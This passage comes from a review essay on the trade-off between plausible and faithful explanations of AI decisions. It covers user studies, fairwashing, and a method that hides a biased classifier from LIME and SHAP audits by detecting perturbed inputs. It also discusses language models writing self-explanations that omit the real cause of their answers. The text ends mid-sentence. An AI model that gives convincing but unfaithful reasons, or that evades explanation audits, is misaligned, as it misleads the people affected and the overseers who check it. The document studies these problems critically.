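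Ratings may also reflect what readers think of the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, along with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the model's written reasoning. The researchers had planted an error in some of the reasoning texts and left the rest intact. People reported an error in 69% of the self-contradictory texts and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those missing a crucial step. They also reported errors in 16% of the intact texts.

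People who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement reduces scrutiny. But participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error may have made them disagree. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds that people reported an error by almost 40% but hardly changed their trust.

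A language model can also supply the ratings, as when Lu and Ma used GPT-4 in place of human experts. This is cheap, but the model may miss the same errors people do. When Park and colleagues gave the same texts to models, the models were also good at finding contradictions and inventions but much worse at finding omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that six models produced without any tampering. A model may therefore give a high rating to an explanation that omits the deciding reason.

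### What convincing explanations do to people

Advice is useful if people accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people do this, using three datasets and a model about as accurate as the participants. People and the model together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve the results further. They made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether or not it was correct.

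In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with language models. They gave 308 American adults obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with links to sources, and some with both. The paragraphs gave reasons to believe the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how the model had reached it.

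In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), five groups of 25 high school graduates judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
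|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| | The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| | A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| | An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
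| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Overall accuracy therefore rose slightly, but people who received a wrong answer were worse off. People also said they would ask a follow-up question about only 28% of wrong answers that came with an explanation, compared with 65% of those without one. Acceptance of wrong answers was high even without an explanation, partly because the researchers kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

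Sources helped more than explanations, even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they offer weak support. People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation visibly contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did, than when there was no explanation. In one case, the answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the population figures in the explanation came to about half.

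Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Their figures for written reasoning don't support this, since the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The groups were also small, with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each, so the seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation could easily be chance.

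Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning texts. The arguments could not be a record of how the AI reached its answer, because a different model wrote them after seeing that answer. Asking users whether they understand a model may therefore favor less faithful explanations.

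Experts respond to plausibility too. The 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans with help from a model and its heat maps. They had given the maps an average plausibility score of 6.45 when their final decision matched the model's, and 3.82 when it didn't. Jin and colleagues estimate that plausible maps made agreement more likely even after allowing for how easy each scan was. But surgeons who had already reached the model's conclusion may have been more inclined to like its map, so the scores probably overstate the map's influence.

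### Explanations designed to mislead

A bank can mislead a loan applicant with a true explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours a certain demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she belonged to the favoured group. Both counterfactuals can be true, but only the one about group membership would give her grounds for a complaint.

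Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far a choice like this can change people's trust. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to decide who gets bail. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted, and wrote three sets of rules that imitated its decisions. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the imitations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

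| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First imitation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second imitation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third imitation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so these percentages are rough, and 9.1% is probably one person. But the gap between 9% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had warned students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

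The third imitation could leave out race and gender and still match almost every decision because other facts about the defendants carried much of the same information. Suppose everyone in one ethnic group lives in the north of a town and everyone else lives in the south. A rule that refuses northerners makes the same decisions as a rule that refuses the group. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with the model on every case and still hide which facts the model uses. Letting people ask questions may help. When six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the model treated different races, only one trusted it.

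Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for flattering explanations. They imagined a company whose customers sue over unfair decisions. Their program, LaundryML, looks for short lists of if-then rules that imitate the company's model but seem fairer. It gives each list a penalty, and a lower penalty is better:

$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

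Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the model give different results. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable results. Raising $\beta$ produces a list that looks fairer but usually matches the model less well. $\lambda$ controls how much weight the program gives to keeping the list short.

For a model that predicted people's incomes, the gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. The best rule list reduced the apparent gap to 5.8 points and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. For a model that predicted reoffending, the best rule list reduced the apparent gap between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8% of people. That explanation would contradict the model's result for about a quarter of the people suing, and some of them would probably notice the mismatch.

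Explaining one decision at a time was easier, because the program only had to match one woman's result and treat men and women with similar records equally. At the strongest fairness setting, it found a list with no apparent unfairness for each of the 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later showed that such explanations can also justify decisions about new people and carry over to other models, and concluded that they would be hard to detect.

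In these cases the company writes the explanation. A regulator might hope to avoid the problem by running LIME or SHAP on the model independently, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a company can prepare for this. The altered records that both methods submit to the model often look unlike any real person, so the company can train a detector to spot them and deploy the classifier

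$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased model and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real applicants get the biased decision, while the explanation mostly describes the harmless model.

Slack and colleagues used an extreme $f$ that decided by race or gender alone. The harmless model relied on one or two decoy features unrelated to either. The table shows how often the attack kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanation.

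| Data | Hidden feature | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Crime in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

SHAP was harder to fool with two decoys because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features. The classifiers built to fool LIME matched the biased model's decisions on all real records, but those built to fool SHAP matched them on only 75% to 91%. The company would also need to know which method the regulator will use, since classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

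The disguise affects only the explanations. A regulator with the model's real decisions could compare the results for each race or gender and easily spot a model that decides by race alone.

### The case against plausibility as a goal

Jin and colleagues argue that choosing or training explanation methods for plausibility produces misleading explanations even when developers don't intend to deceive anyone. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they object to treating human reasons as the correct answer. They think an explanation method should work like a microscope and show what is there.

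An odd explanation can also be a useful warning. If a heat map for a brain scan highlights the edge of the skull, a doctor has reason to doubt the model's diagnosis. If the developers then switch to an explanation method whose maps nearly always highlight the tumour, the model makes as many mistakes as before, but the doctor loses the clue that would have revealed them.

To see what this costs, suppose the doctor either accepts the model's diagnosis or decides alone. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy, $H$ the doctor's, $a_1$ the share of right diagnoses the doctor accepts, and $a_0$ the share of wrong ones. If the doctor alone is equally accurate on both kinds of case, the accuracy of the two together is

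$$T = A\,a_1 + H\left[A(1-a_1) + (1-A)(1-a_0)\right]$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a doctor 70%. If the doctor accepts 90% of the model's right diagnoses and 40% of its wrong ones, and relies on their own judgment for the rest, the combined accuracy is 86%, better than either alone. If more plausible explanation maps lead the doctor to accept 90% of the wrong diagnoses too, accuracy falls to 79%, slightly worse than using the model without the doctor. Jin and colleagues prove that whenever plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the pair can't be more accurate than the better of the two.

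The ratings that Palod and colleagues collected fit this argument. When participants found the model's written reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Unconvincing reasoning seems to have helped them notice wrong answers, which they might have missed if the text had been more polished.

Heat maps may not give much warning that a prediction is wrong. Jin and colleagues cite one of their earlier evaluations, in which maps for right and wrong predictions were about equally plausible. In another, the correlation between plausibility and prediction quality was only 0.3 to 0.4. In their new analysis of 16 explanation methods for a brain tumour classifier, the methods whose maps were more plausible on average also produced more plausible maps for wrong predictions. This is roughly what one would expect,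 because a method that makes all its maps more plausible also does so for wrong predictions. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility.

Jin and colleagues would still measure plausibility, but they think a good method gives plausible explanations when the model is right and implausible ones when it is wrong. Developers could test for this instead of rewarding plausibility in every case.

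### Why plausibility still matters

People learn nothing from an explanation they can't follow, even if it is faithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model with two parts. The first part selects words from a film review, and the second classifies the review using only those words. Many researchers would call the selected words a faithful explanation because the classification depends only on them. But the first part could select words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones, and the second part could then classify the review by their position. A reader would look for the reason for the classification in the words' meanings and not find it.

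This can happen to some degree by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict such models' decisions from the pattern of selected positions alone. On news stories with four possible topics, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The result doesn't prove that the models used the pattern, but nothing in their design prevented them from doing so.

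People also read reasons into an explanation, regardless of what its designer intended. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 1944 experiment in which people attributed emotions and intentions to moving shapes. Someone who sees highlighted words will likewise assume that the model picked them as evidence for its decision, or that it summarized the text with them before deciding. A designer who ignores these assumptions can mislead people with a technically accurate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose that the model first decide from the whole text, and that a second step then find words that are enough on their own to lead the model to the same decision, so that readers who take those words as supporting evidence are right.

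This is an argument for explanations that people can interpret correctly, even if those explanations don't resemble the reasons people would give. Jin and colleagues describe a classifier that identifies a bee by the flower next to it. A heat map with a caption naming the flower would make this clear, although no person would give the flower as a reason. But familiar reasons take less effort to follow. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation criteria, keeps plausibility as a goal partly because it makes explanations easier to interpret and accept.

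An explanation that resembles an expert's reasoning can also be evidence that the model learned the right thing. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate on one hospital's scans, but one relies on the tumour and the other on a mark left by the hospital's scanner. The first is more likely to work at other hospitals, and a doctor could tell them apart by checking which explanation makes medical sense. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) says that clinicians need plausibility for this kind of check, provided the explanation is faithful. Jin and colleagues accept that training a model to match experts' reasons can improve the model if the explanation method stays fixed.

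The check works only if the explanation method would have revealed the scanner mark. If the developers chose the method because its maps usually highlight tumours, it might produce the same reassuring map for both classifiers.

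## When plausibility costs faithfulness

Suppose the bank's model relies mainly on an applicant's postcode, but readers of its explanations expect a refusal to depend on income. "Your postcode counted against you" is faithful but seems odd, while "your income was too low" is plausible but false. Rewording can't resolve this, because the true reason depends on the model's calculation, not on what readers expect to hear.

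A simple score shows how far the two can conflict. Let $M$ be the set of features the model used, $H$ the set people expect, and $E$ the set in the explanation. If faithfulness is the overlap (intersection over union) of $E$ with $M$, and plausibility is the overlap of $E$ with $H$, then

$$\text{faithfulness} + \text{plausibility} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

This follows from the triangle inequality, because one minus the overlap behaves like a distance. If the model uses exactly the features people expect, an explanation can score 1 on both. If the two sets share nothing, the scores add up to at most 1. Naming only the postcode scores 1 and 0, and naming both postcode and income scores 0.5 and 0.5. This is an idealised case, because real models use features to varying degrees and nobody can read off $M$ directly.

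Plausibility and faithfulness conflict most where the model departs furthest from people's expectations, which is also where people most need an explanation. An applicant refused because of her low income learns little from a faithful explanation that she hadn't guessed, but one refused because of her postcode may learn that she has grounds for a complaint.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* that once an explanation method is truthful, making its output more plausible without losing truthfulness forces the model to use the same reasons as people. They also distinguish an explanation's content from its form, and argue that an explanation can be in human "language" without using people's exact "words". A bank that wants to stay truthful can therefore change the model or present its existing reasons more clearly.

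### Training a model to fit its explanation

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, change the model. Their method trains a text classifier together with a highlighter, which scores each word's importance to the classifier's answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

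$L_{\text{task}}$ penalises wrong answers. $L_{\text{comp}}$ penalises the classifier if it can still predict the right answer without the highlighted words, and $L_{\text{suff}}$ penalises it if it can't predict the right answer from those words alone. $L_{\text{plaus}}$ penalises highlights that differ from the words people marked. The weights $\alpha$ set the relative importance of these terms.

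In the version with two separate networks, the highlighter learns only from $L_{\text{plaus}}$, so it learns to imitate how people highlight. The classifier learns from the other three penalties, so it learns to depend on whatever the highlighter selects. The method thus makes an explanation faithful by changing the classifier to fit the explanation.

The table compares this version with one that Chan and colleagues trained for faithfulness but not plausibility, and that uses a gradient method to pick words. The plausibility score, out of 100, measures how well the highlights match those made by people. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency indicate faithfulness.

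| Dataset | Plausibility: faithfulness only | Plausibility: both goals | Comprehensiveness: faithfulness only | Comprehensiveness: both goals | Sufficiency: faithfulness only | Sufficiency: both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 48 | 86 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 45 | 87 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
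| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 47 | 76 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Movies (whole film reviews) | 9 | 94 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 19 | 72 | 0.51 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.17 |

On SST and e-SNLI, the extra plausibility did not reduce faithfulness by either measure, and on CoS-E it reduced it only slightly. On MultiRC, the classifier depended far less on the highlighted words. The Movies scores also fell, but they varied a lot between training runs. The classifiers' task performance differed by less than 1.5 points on every dataset, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the loss on MultiRC.

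The two versions also choose words differently, so the plausibility goal may not explain the whole gap. A closer comparison is with a version that keeps the separate highlighter but drops the two faithfulness penalties. Adding the penalties to that version raised comprehensiveness from 0.14 to 0.32 on SST without reducing plausibility, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 on MultiRC.

The good results also have a weakness, because the penalties reward almost exactly what the measures test. Chan and colleagues got a comprehensiveness score of 0.30 on SST when they trained with both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness penalties, but 0.17 without the comprehensiveness penalty. A classifier can also learn to respond correctly to texts with missing words without changing how it treats complete ones. Slack and colleagues exploited the same difference between real and altered inputs when they built classifiers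 to fool LIME. A fairer test would use a measure that was not used in training.

Chan and colleagues checked plausibility in a second way. Five people looked at highlighted words in 50 film-review sentences and guessed which answer the model had given. They were right 84% of the time with highlights from UNIREX and 41% with those from a rival method, A2R+P, although the two methods had almost the same plausibility score on SST. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to A2R+P highlighting the words people would expect for the correct answer even when its own answer was different, which made its explanations misleading.

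### Adding people's reasons to the training data

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, leave the explanation method alone and train only the classifier. They minimise

$$w_1 L_{\text{task}} + w_2 L_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

$L_{\text{rationale}}$ compares the classifier's output on the words that people marked with its output on random sets of words from the same text. The penalty is low when the marked words point to the correct class more strongly than the random ones do. If the classifier comes to rely on the marked words, an ordinary method such as LIME should highlight them.

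For DistilBERT, a small language model, the researchers varied the weights to produce 30 hate-speech classifiers and looked for the Pareto frontier between accuracy and plausibility. Compared with ordinary training, the most plausible classifier gained 1.1 points of plausibility and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. The average gain was small partly because many explanations already matched people's marks perfectly. Without those, the gain was 3.3 points.

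Resck and colleagues then tried three types of classifier on three datasets and picked a good compromise in each of the nine cases. Plausibility always rose, by between 0.4 and 7 points. Accuracy fell in four cases, by more than nine points in the worst case, and rose slightly in the other five. They argue that a trade-off must exist because a model can't match people's reasons more closely without leaving the optimum for its original task. This is true of the penalty on the training data, but a model with a slightly higher training penalty can still do better on new texts.

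They report that their method preserves faithfulness, though this depends on the measure. Sufficiency improved in seven of nine cases and stayed the same in two, while comprehensiveness fell slightly in six. In a separate comparison with an earlier method that trains a model's attention to follow people's marks, their classifier had higher plausibility (73 against 72) and slightly better sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness was lower (0.40 against 0.53).

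The better sufficiency is weak evidence of faithfulness because Resck and colleagues trained the classifier on marked words without the rest of the text. This training would naturally make it more confident on the similar fragments used in a sufficiency test. The lower comprehensiveness suggests that the classifier could still make the same prediction from the remaining text when those words were removed.

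In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested four small language models on six datasets and found that sufficiency mostly reflects how the surrounding words affect the prediction. In one positive film review, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" produced a more confident prediction than the full text, because the other words made a positive prediction less likely. Training on the marked words improved the classifier for some combinations of task and model but not others, and a good sufficiency score did not predict when it would help.

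Resck and colleagues also answer the ethical objection to pursuing plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations built to persuade, but Resck and colleagues change the model and leave the explanation method alone. This is a good answer if the explanation method is faithful, which they say they assume. For the language models, they also trained only the final layer, so most of the calculation stayed the same.

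A bank could use the same approach to replace its postcode model with one that relies on income. "Your income was too low" would then be plausible and true for new applicants. It would still be false for anyone the old model had refused, and the bank would still owe them the real reason, which was their postcode.

### What a short explanation leaves out

If the bank keeps its model, it can still make the true reason easier to follow. Jin and colleagues describe how a doctor interprets a heat map of a brain scan. The map shows only which regions mattered, so the doctor has to work out that these regions show enhancement (they appear brighter) and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. When the map highlights an unexpected region, the doctor has no medical knowledge to explain why it mattered. A description of what the model found there would help, without moving the highlight to a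 more familiar place. The bank could similarly help the applicant understand its reason, even if she still objects to it, by telling her that borrowers in her postcode had defaulted more often in its data.

Even a clearly worded explanation may have to leave things out. Suppose that postcode takes 4 points off an applicant's score, income takes off 2, and debt and length of employment take off 1 each. A notice with room for two reasons is most faithful if it names postcode and income, which account for 6 of the 8 points. Readers might find income and debt more plausible, though they account for only 3. Both notices are true but incomplete, and a full list would include every reason that readers expect. The length limit lets the bank make the explanation more plausible by choosing what to omit.

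*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that an explanation can become less faithful once its complexity drops below some threshold. One remedy is to set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. If the bank required a notice to cover at least 70% of the lost points, the notice could name postcode and income, but income and debt would not cover enough.

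Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user set the balance directly. Most attribution methods follow a fixed recipe. Theirs searches for the scores $E$ that minimise a weighted sum of penalties for a fixed model $f$:

$$E^* = \arg\min_E \sum_i \lambda_i L_i(E; f)$$

The faithfulness penalty is usually the squared distance between the explanation and the model's gradient. A robustness penalty applies when different inputs get different explanations, and a smoothness penalty applies when related features, such as neighbouring pixels, get different scores. The complexity penalty adds up the sizes of all the scores.

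To see how the weights work, suppose that the slope for income is 1 for one applicant and 5 for another, similar applicant. Their explanations are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the method minimises

$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 5)^2 + \lambda (w_1 - w_2)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the applicants get the true slopes, 1 and 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$ they get 2 and 4, and as $\lambda$ grows both approach 3. The explanations become more consistent with each other but less accurate.

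Tadesse and colleagues state that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. By their own formulas, most linear models are not exempt either. For example, the gradient of the bank's original model, (2, −3), has a complexity of 5, while a useless explanation of (0, 0) has a complexity of 0.

They compared their method with several others on simple mathematical functions of three inputs. Adding more noise to SmoothGrad is supposed to make its explanations steadier, but it didn't always do so. On a cubic function it reduced faithfulness and left robustness unchanged, and on an exponential function it could make both worse. In these cases SmoothGrad was not on the frontier between faithfulness and robustness, so someone who saw only its results could not tell how much faithfulness must be given up for a steadier explanation. For most of the functions, only the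 new method covered the whole frontier.

Although these experiments rightly keep the model fixed when testing the trade-off, they don't measure plausibility. Smooth, short explanations are easier to read, but nobody in the study judged whether they were convincing. The best balance also depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite research in which people were better at checking models for compliance when explanations were faithful, even if complex, and better at answering "what if" questions when explanations were robust.

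### Studies in which the two rise together

Other studies suggest that plausibility and faithfulness don't conflict. In the comparison by Lu and Ma, Shapley values and LIME did well on both. For one of the two models, on a task of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, Shapley values had a comprehensiveness of 0.89 and LIME 0.69, against 0.13 to 0.44 for the four gradient and attention methods. GPT-4's list of important words, made without access to the model's calculation, scored 0.58, also higher than all four. The model seems to have relied largely on the words a reader would expect on this task, so by the fixed-model argument an explanation could be plausible with little loss of faithfulness.

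The evidence on plausibility is weaker than it looks. The overlap of more than 60% with GPT-4's four top-ranked words comes from texts that averaged only seven to nine words. Two random sets of four words from a seven-word text would share 57% of their words on average. Like occlusion, Shapley values and LIME have a built-in advantage on tests that delete words.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared models instead of methods. They asked six versions of Google's Gemma-2 language model to answer questions and then explain the answers in words. To measure faithfulness they used activation patching:

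1. Run the model on the question and record its activations.
2. Replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run it again.
3. Repeat the second run with one recorded activation put back, and measure how far the original output recovers.
4. Do this for each layer and each word from the altered ones onwards, which gives a map of what influenced the output.

Yeo and colleagues made one map for the answer and another for the explanation, and used the similarity between the two as the faithfulness score. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the explanations' plausibility. On both tasks where they compared the scores, models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones.

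Yeo and colleagues urge caution because they tested only six models. The models also differed in size and training. Versions trained to follow instructions had higher faithfulness scores than the basic versions in all nine comparisons, and answered more questions correctly in eight of them. General ability could therefore have raised both scores without one affecting the other. The faithfulness score also can't show that an explanation is true. Two similar maps show only that the same words and layers influenced the answer and the explanation. For example, an applicant's postcode could lead a model both to refuse her and to write that her income was too low.

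Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, tested six language models on two sets of medical questions and combined the two properties into one score, the harmonic mean:

$$\text{LExT} = \frac{2PF}{P + F}$$

Here $P$ is plausibility and $F$ is faithfulness, each between 0 and 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so high plausibility can't make up for low faithfulness. On questions about treating pain, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest plausibility of the six models, 0.79, but its faithfulness was 0.23, so its harmonic mean was 0.36. On questions about medical research, the same model scored 0.74 for plausibility and 0.65 for faithfulness.

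Across the six models, plausibility on the pain questions ranged only from 0.66 to 0.79, while faithfulness ranged from 0.19 to 0.58. The plausibility range is narrow partly because half of that score measures whether a model's explanations stay consistent when it gets the same or a reworded question, and every model scored nearly 1 on that half. In the published scores, plausibility and faithfulness are positively correlated, at about 0.4 on the pain questions and 0.8 on the research questions, but six models are again too few to conclude much from. One of the three faithfulness tests also checks only whether an explanation can answer questions derived from itself, which reveals little about how the model reached its decision.

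### How a correlation can hide a trade-off

These positive correlations are compatible with a trade-off. Suppose a weak model can offer an explanation that scores 0.4 for faithfulness and 0.3 for plausibility, or one with those scores reversed. A stronger model can offer 0.8 and 0.7, or the reverse. The stronger model does better on both properties, but within each model, gaining some of one still means losing some of the other.

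Comparing explanation methods for a single model can mislead in the same way. A poor method can be worse than another on both plausibility and faithfulness, as the gradient and attention methods may have been in Lu and Ma's study, so replacing it with the better method improves both. The trade-off appears only among the best available explanations. A correlation between the two properties across models also doesn't show that faithfulness will rise with plausibility as models improve. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that more capable models may give more plausible reasons without becoming more faithful.

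Averages over many decisions can also hide the conflict. Suppose a model uses the expected features in 95% of its decisions and entirely different ones in the other 5%. By the earlier formula, the two scores can sum to at most 2 in each ordinary case and at most 1 in each unusual one, so the average limit is 1.95. A study that reported only averages would find almost no conflict, even if all the refusals based on postcode were among the 5%. A better test would keep one model fixed, select decisions where researchers know it used an unexpected reason, and measure how much faithfulness falls in those decisions as plausibility rises.

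## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications could also have the model write out its reasons for a refusal, with no separate explanation method. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls such accounts self-explanations. The model might name the words that mattered most, describe a change that would have altered its answer, or set out its reasoning in steps. It produces these explanations as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token, and nothing in that process requires them to match the calculation behind the decision.

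### Why self-explanations tend to sound right

Language models first learn from an enormous collection of human writing. When that writing includes a refused loan and the reason for it, the reason came from a person, so the model learns which reasons people usually give. Developers then train the model on human approval. People compare its responses, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. The reward in this second stage has the form

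$$R(\text{question}, \text{answer}, \text{explanation})$$

A language model's written explanation of its answer doesn't show the activations that produced the answer. Suppose one model refuses an applicant because of her income and another refuses her because of her postcode, but both write "your income was too low". The two explanations earn the same reward. If the second model wrote that it had used her postcode, a rater who found that reason odd would probably give the explanation a lower score, so training would push the model towards the false one.

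Agarwal and colleagues argue that this kind of training makes language models favour plausibility over faithfulness, and that the demand for user-friendly products may worsen the imbalance. They want developers to decide which property each application needs. For example, a doctor who trusts an unfaithful explanation of a diagnosis could choose the wrong treatment. Their paper reviews other people's tests and doesn't measure whether faithfulness fell as explanations became more plausible. As with other explanations, the two properties conflict most when people don't expect the true reason.

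*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, says that models may invent facts or tell users what they want to hear. It also says that self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

### Before the answer or after it

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, though it may still be accurate, since the model can draw on the same question and some of the same internal information. But a chain of thought comes before the answer and can be part of the calculation. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model is asked how many apples John has left if he starts with five and gives two away. It writes "5 − 2 = 3" and then answers "3". Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the model can copy the result from its own text.

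For harder problems, writing also allows a longer calculation. Current language models pass each token through a fixed number of layers, $L$. Without writing anything, such a model can carry out a sequence of at most about $L$ dependent steps. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so $n$ tokens allow roughly

$$n \times L$$

steps. For a model with 80 layers, 100 written tokens raise the limit from 80 to about 8,000. A calculation that needs more than 80 steps in sequence has to pass some of its intermediate results through the text.

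A model may also settle on an answer immediately and then write steps that lead to it. These steps appear before the answer but work like an explanation written after it. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the steps produced the answer or were written to justify it, so researchers have devised tests that alter the question or the text.

### Planting a reason in the question

Researchers can know the real reason for a model's answer if they plant an unexpected one. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer always came first. Models picked up the pattern and followed it to wrong answers on new questions, and their written reasoning changed to support those answers.

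Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking a model whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could well take one. When they swapped the two options, the model again chose B, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders don't usually take throw-ins. Either explanation might convince a reader who hadn't seen the other. Neither includes the order of the options, the only thing that had changed.

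The popular hint test works in a similar way. The hint might be a remark that an expert favours option C. The researchers ask each question with and without the hint, keep the cases in which the answer switched to C, and calculate

$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose text mentions the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

If the hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentions it in 50 of those cases, the admission rate is 25%. This rate covers only those 200 questions and doesn't show how faithful the model was on the other 800.

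Some answers would have changed even without the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that language models can give different answers and explanations when they receive the same input twice. A model that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time will give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs. Unless researchers repeat each question, they may attribute a chance change to the hint and then count the model as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

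Better models also make the test less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests based on misleading prompts or reasoning errors work only when the model fails. If a newer model follows the hint on only ten questions, the rate at which it admits using the hint is based on those ten cases, which may be unusual. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

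Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation can leave something out without being false. A person who chose option C partly because an expert favoured it might give a correct argument for C without mentioning the expert. Under the hint test, that explanation would count as unfaithful even if the argument also affected the choice.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Agarwal and colleagues describe two versions from a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues. The first cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer at once. Let $m(t)$ be the share of answers that match the original ones when the model has only a fraction $t$ of its reasoning. The score is the area above this curve:

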